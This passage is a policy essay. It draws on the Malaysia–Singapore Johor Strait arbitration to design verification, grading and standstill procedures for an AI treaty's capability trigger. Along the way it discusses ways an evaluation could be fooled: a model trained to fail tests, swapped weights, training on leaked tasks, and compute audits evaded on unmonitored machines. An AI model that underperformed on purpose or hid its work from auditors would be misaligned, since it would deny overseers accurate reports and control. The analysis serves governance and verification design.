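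*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) comes closer to a capability trigger. It recommends a treaty under which governments would pause a model's development if AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk. But an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so governments would have to recognise each other's results. In a dispute, the accused state's own institute would then assess the model. Malaysia objected to much the same arrangement in 2003.

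*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a council of experts that would decide when to relax a limit on training. A government might reject the council's verdict on the overall danger because it weighs unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts, or is more or less cautious than they are. Finke's alternative is to ask the council narrower questions. The Johor experts had a narrow task of this kind, since they studied physical effects and not the law.

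Other proposals name institutions that could take part. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a scientific advice commission and a mechanism for adjudicating disputes. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common framework for testing the most advanced models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects American and Chinese expert bodies to set up channels for technical evaluation, but notes that China still lacks an evaluator with clear authority. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said new talks between the two governments would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

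### A procedure inferred from the Johor case

The procedure below is inferred from the Johor case and applied to an invented dispute. A treaty between States A and B requires them to halt training once a model completes at least half of an agreed class of AI research tasks, each of which takes a skilled person a 40-hour week. A company in B sells online access to a new model but has not released its weights. A's safety institute buys access and tests the model on 50 such tasks. The model completes 28, or 56 per cent, and A announces that it has reached the treaty's threshold. B's institute tests the model on 50 tasks of its own, reports 22 successes, or 44 per cent, and denies that the model has reached the threshold.

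Both institutes may have tested honestly. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the margin of error for a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 50 per cent on 50 tasks, that is about 14 points either way. A's result is consistent with a true rate from 42 to 70 per cent, and B's with one from 30 to 58 per cent, so neither shows which side of the line the model is on. To cut the margin to 5 points, testers would need about 384 tasks (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05²).

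A treaty could require fewer tasks if it defined the trigger as success on one fixed list. Eight attempts at each of 50 listed tasks would then be enough to bring the margin down to 5 points. But the score would apply only to those 50 tasks, and B's company would have a strong reason to find out what they were and train on them.

State A would first need a court that can act before the arbitrators assemble, so an AI treaty would need an equivalent of ITLOS. Both states could name a small chamber of judges when they ratify the treaty, and the chamber could make an interim order within ten days of A's complaint. A should be able to apply as soon as B's five days to explain have passed, even if B says talks are going well. Otherwise B could delay the case by continuing to talk.

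The judges should set the question themselves, since the Johor governments needed several rounds of negotiation to agree on theirs. A suitable question would be whether the model completes at least half of the tasks in the class with its safety filters off and with stated tools, time and number of attempts. B would identify the model by depositing a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. The experts would not say whether the model is dangerous or whether B has broken the treaty.

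The Johor formula, under which each state appoints two experts, is a good start but allows an even split. A fifth expert, chosen in advance by both states, could break a tie, but a government that lost by three votes to two might dismiss the result as one person's opinion. It would therefore be best for the fifth expert to vote only on questions the other four have not settled by a deadline. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body keep lists of approved inspectors. Similar lists of experts could allow appointments to be made in days rather than the three months they took in the Johor case.

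Experts on AI would also need a contractor, as the Johor experts needed DHI, to write the tasks, measure how long they take people, and run the tests. Most of this has to happen before any dispute. Even METR, a specialist organisation, had only 31 tasks in January 2026 that take people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). One human attempt at each of 384 week-long tasks would take 15,360 hours, so 50 people working full time would need nearly eight weeks. At an assumed US$100 an hour, this would cost about US$1.5 million. Finding 50 qualified people who do not work for one of the companies concerned would be harder than finding the money.

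The contractor would have to hide the tasks from both governments until the test. The Johor arrangement is a poor model for this, because officials from both sides helped to run DHI's contract.

Each side also has secrets to protect during the test. Scher and colleagues propose holding evaluations at the technical body's premises or in a monitored data centre, without giving states access to models they did not train. In the hypothetical, the model's weights would stay in a data centre in B, the contractor would bring the tasks on its own machines, and all the experts would read the records of what the model did.

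B could still cheat by substituting a weaker model. The hash guards against this only if someone also checks that the company runs the same weights for its customers and its own staff. One claim that verification tools might check, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, is that a given set of chips is running one specific model that has passed certain tests. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, is more guarded and describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

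A model that B has trained to fail is harder to catch. The experts could fine-tune it (train it briefly on similar tasks) and see whether its score jumps. But fine-tuning requires the deepest level of access, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews work by some researchers who would reserve tests at that level for public auditors with security clearance. A's experts would have no clearance from B. The contractor could do the fine-tuning and show them only the scores, but then A would have to trust the contractor a good deal.

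### Grades and a rule fixed before testing

The Johor experts graded each impact, but no grade had an automatic consequence, and the governments negotiated the remedies afterwards. That worked because the remedies were fairly cheap. In a dispute over a capability trigger, each side would know which interpretation it wanted as soon as it saw the scores, so the judges should attach a consequence to every grade before the tests begin.

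| Score on 384 tasks | Grade | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 45 per cent or less | Below the trigger | The standstill ends |
| Between 45 and 55 per cent | Near the trigger | The standstill continues for 30 days while the contractor runs more tasks |
| 55 per cent or more | Trigger reached | The treaty's halt on training applies |

Under this rule, a model with a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent would get the top grade only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent would get it about 98 per cent of the time. The drawback is that the middle grade is wide, so a model with a true rate of 52 per cent, which has reached the trigger, would usually be graded as near it. Governments that feared a missed danger more than a false alarm could put the upper boundary at 50 per cent, but they would then stop a model with a true rate of 48 per cent about a fifth of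 the time.

More tasks cannot remove the uncertainty about what counts as a week's work. Analysts often state a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A "40-hour" task could then take 17 hours or 92. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. In the hypothetical, either side could argue about this for months. The treaty should therefore make the contractor's measured times final before anyone knows which model they will apply to.

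### Timetable, interim report and a split

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The Johor study took 13 months from the Order to the final report, which is long enough for about 3.6 doublings. If the leading models kept to this pace, their time horizon would be about twelve times as long at the end of such a study as at the start.

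The estimate does not depend much on the details of METR's method, since ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. With an error of that size, the horizon would grow about 10- to 16-fold. Even at the slower pace METR found for 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled about every seven months, it would grow 3.6-fold in 13 months.

However, a twelvefold increase in time horizon need not mean a twelvefold increase in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trigger set between 2 and 30 minutes would be a bad choice, because models would cross it almost at once.

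An AI study would have to be much faster than the Johor one. The table assumes a 90-day procedure and the 3.6-month doubling time.

| Step | Day in the hypothetical | Rise in time horizon by then | Day in the Johor case, from Malaysia's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused state's first detailed answer | 5 | 3 per cent | 13 |
| Interim order | 10 | 7 per cent | 96 |
| Interim report | 40 | 29 per cent | 448 |
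| Final report | 90 | 77 per cent | 490 |

The interim report on Area D came too late to affect a year of filling, so an order in an AI dispute should set a date for the interim report. By day 40 the contractor might have results for 100 tasks, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The standstill would tighten if the model scored 60 per cent or more and loosen if it scored 40 per cent or less. Checking the results twice raises the chance of wrongly acting against a model whose true score is exactly 50 per cent, but to no more than 5 per cent.

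By day 90, B's company may well have a newer model. If the old model reached the trigger, its successors should count under the treaty as having reached it too, unless B shows otherwise. If the old model did not reach it, that finding should apply only to the weights the experts tested.

With the rule fixed in advance, the experts' disagreements would mostly be about whether particular runs were valid. They might dispute a run, for instance, because the model had found the answer online. A few runs can decide the grade. A model that completes 215 of 384 tasks scores 56 per cent and has reached the trigger. If two experts persuade the others to exclude 20 of its successes, its score falls to 195 of 364, or 53.6 per cent, which is only near the trigger.

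In the hypothetical, a run should count unless three of the five experts reject it. Any two experts should be able to send an objection to the arbitrators, who would rule within 30 days. The standstill should continue for those 30 days and then lapse unless the arbitrators extend it. If it lasted until everyone agreed, A's appointees could prolong it by refusing to sign, and if it ended with the final report, B's appointees would have an equally good reason to withhold agreement.

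### Choosing the standstill

Singapore kept filling Area D but promised not to fix its final edge. For an AI model, the equivalent question is which of B's next steps nobody could undo. The three obvious candidates compare as follows for a three-month standstill.

| Measure | Could B undo the step later? | Cost to B | How A could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training | Largely, by deleting the new model | Up to three months of progress | Fairly easy at known data centres, hard at hidden ones |
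| Bar release of the weights | No, because others will have copies | A later release; little for a company that keeps its models closed | Publication is visible at once, a secret transfer is not |
| Bar use of the model to build its successor | Partly; B can delete the successor but keeps what it learned | Perhaps up to one and a half months of progress | Only with audited records of nearly all B's computing |

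The bar on release is the easiest to justify. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, the company cannot recall them, whatever the experts find. A three-month delay does very little harm to a company like the one in the hypothetical, though it would do more to a developer whose business depends on publishing its models. The bar would also have to cover transfers to other companies and governments, and A could not see those transfers.

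How much the third measure would set B back depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the gain but had no decisive evidence for this. If AI accounted for all of it, and B's researchers had to work without any AI, they would lose half of three months' progress. Across METR's range, the loss would be between three weeks' and two months' progress. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the order would bar only the disputed model and the researchers could keep using older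 ones.

This measure is by far the hardest to check. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can evade almost any such restriction by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland proposes that companies report how they use all their computing power and that outside auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that extra safeguards could keep the error in such audits to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried hard to deceive the auditors. In their example, a company normally spends 66 per cent of its computing on making models more capable. If the auditors missed 6 per cent of the total, the company could secretly continue about one-eleventh of that research.

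The order could instead cap the share of computing that B may spend on such research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be as good as or slightly better than bars on using advanced models for research, and would ideally combine the two. They expect a cap to slow research immediately and a bar to work over the longer term. The immediate effect matters more for a standstill of three months.

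Pausing training is easier to verify than the other limits on research. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to detect that a new model is being created than that an existing one is being used for forbidden work. With 2025 algorithms, training needs far faster connections between chips than ordinary use does, so connecting chips only with slow cables would largely prevent training. Inspectors can also confirm that chips are switched off. But a pause is the most burdensome limit, and it stops a step that B can mostly reverse.

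Reversibility therefore favours a graduated order. From day 10, B may not release or transfer the weights, may not use the model to build its successor, and must open its computing records to auditors. Training may continue with older models as assistants, but must stop if the interim score reaches 60 per cent or if B withholds the records. ITLOS left open who would decide whether a measure at Area D was necessary. Here, the score and the auditors' findings would determine whether training stops. The audit is the weak point because it depends on tools that nobody has used against a government determined to evade them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals it reviews rely on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough.

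### Objections to the analogy

Secrecy was barely an issue in the Johor Strait case, but a model's weights are worth stealing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the trade-off between transparency and security among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. A doesn't need the weights, only a grade it has good reason to trust. Still, Anthropic redacted part of METR's assessment of its research, as Mowshowitz complained, and a government would probably have more reason to withhold information from a rival. The judges would have to list what B may withhold and treat any further secrecy as a refusal to cooperate.

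The objection about speed can only be partly answered. Standing lists of experts would speed up appointments, but the Johor study itself took ten months. A study of an AI model could conceivably take 90 days, because the tests can run in parallel on many computers and a contractor can prepare the tasks years ahead. But nobody has yet run 384 week-long tasks that quickly, and at the current pace the leading models would improve considerably during those 90 days.

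B would also hold nearly all the evidence. Malaysia could at least survey its own shore, but A could test B's model only while B's company sold access to it, and could learn nothing about a model that the company kept for internal use. The natural remedy is an adverse inference, meaning that if B denies the experts access, the judges treat the trigger as reached. This is harsh, because B cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, but B would only have to give the experts access, not prove anything. A could also abuse the rule by making accusations in order to see inside B's laboratories. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Judge Lucky's idea of a promise to pay for losses would further discourage weak claims.

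If B's company has already published the weights, the study would be easier because A could run the model itself, but a standstill would come too late to prevent anything. The treaty would therefore have to require notice far enough before a release for a state to object.

Powerful states may never agree to give a court compulsory jurisdiction. But governments willing to accept a trigger would already have given up more freedom than a 90-day study would take from them. B might also leave the treaty when A complains. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a data centre for the most advanced AI. With that notice period, the experts would finish a month before B could leave.

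The most damaging objection is that a joint study depends on goodwill. Malaysia and Singapore had enough goodwill by 2004, and Singapore only had to redraw part of a shoreline. B might have to halt its most valuable industry, and fixed grades would make a refusal obvious without preventing it. Finke assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Scher and colleagues would ultimately allow sabotage or military strikes against a state that was building superintelligence. Both sides would need to trust a finding that could lead to an air strike, which favors a joint study, but a government that expects a strike is also less likely to let foreign experts in.

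### A full halt during the study, or none

The best argument for a full halt is that two governments set the trigger at that level because they thought training beyond it too dangerous. If A is right, any further training is what the treaty exists to prevent. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and losing a quarter of a year is trivial by comparison. They would also require chips to be switched off whenever the technical body cannot make sure that nobody is using them for forbidden work. A halt would also solve most of the auditing problems, at least in the data centres that A knows about.

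A's claim may be false, however, and the halt would then harm B. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later in a worse position. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, explains why a slowdown by only one country does not work. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If B were the leader and stopped for three months while A carried on, B could lose three-sevenths of that lead, and a halt as long as the Johor study would leave it six months behind. A would then have a strong incentive to accuse B of reaching the trigger with every new model.

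That calculation probably overstates the loss. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a slowdown by American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less to steal. The judges could also make A share the burden. Only Singapore was building in 2003, but both parties to an AI treaty may be training models, so the judges could order both to stop. A government that risked having to halt its own laboratories would think harder before making a weak accusation.

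The choice depends mostly on how likely B's next three months of training are to produce something that B could not control or contain. Someone who thinks this quite likely should want the halt, while someone who thinks it remote should want no more than the bar on release. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that partial measures could allow enough time for a study. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. But a cap, like the bar on building a successor, depends on a reliable audit. If B kept its computing records closed, A would have little reason to accept anything less than switching off the chips.
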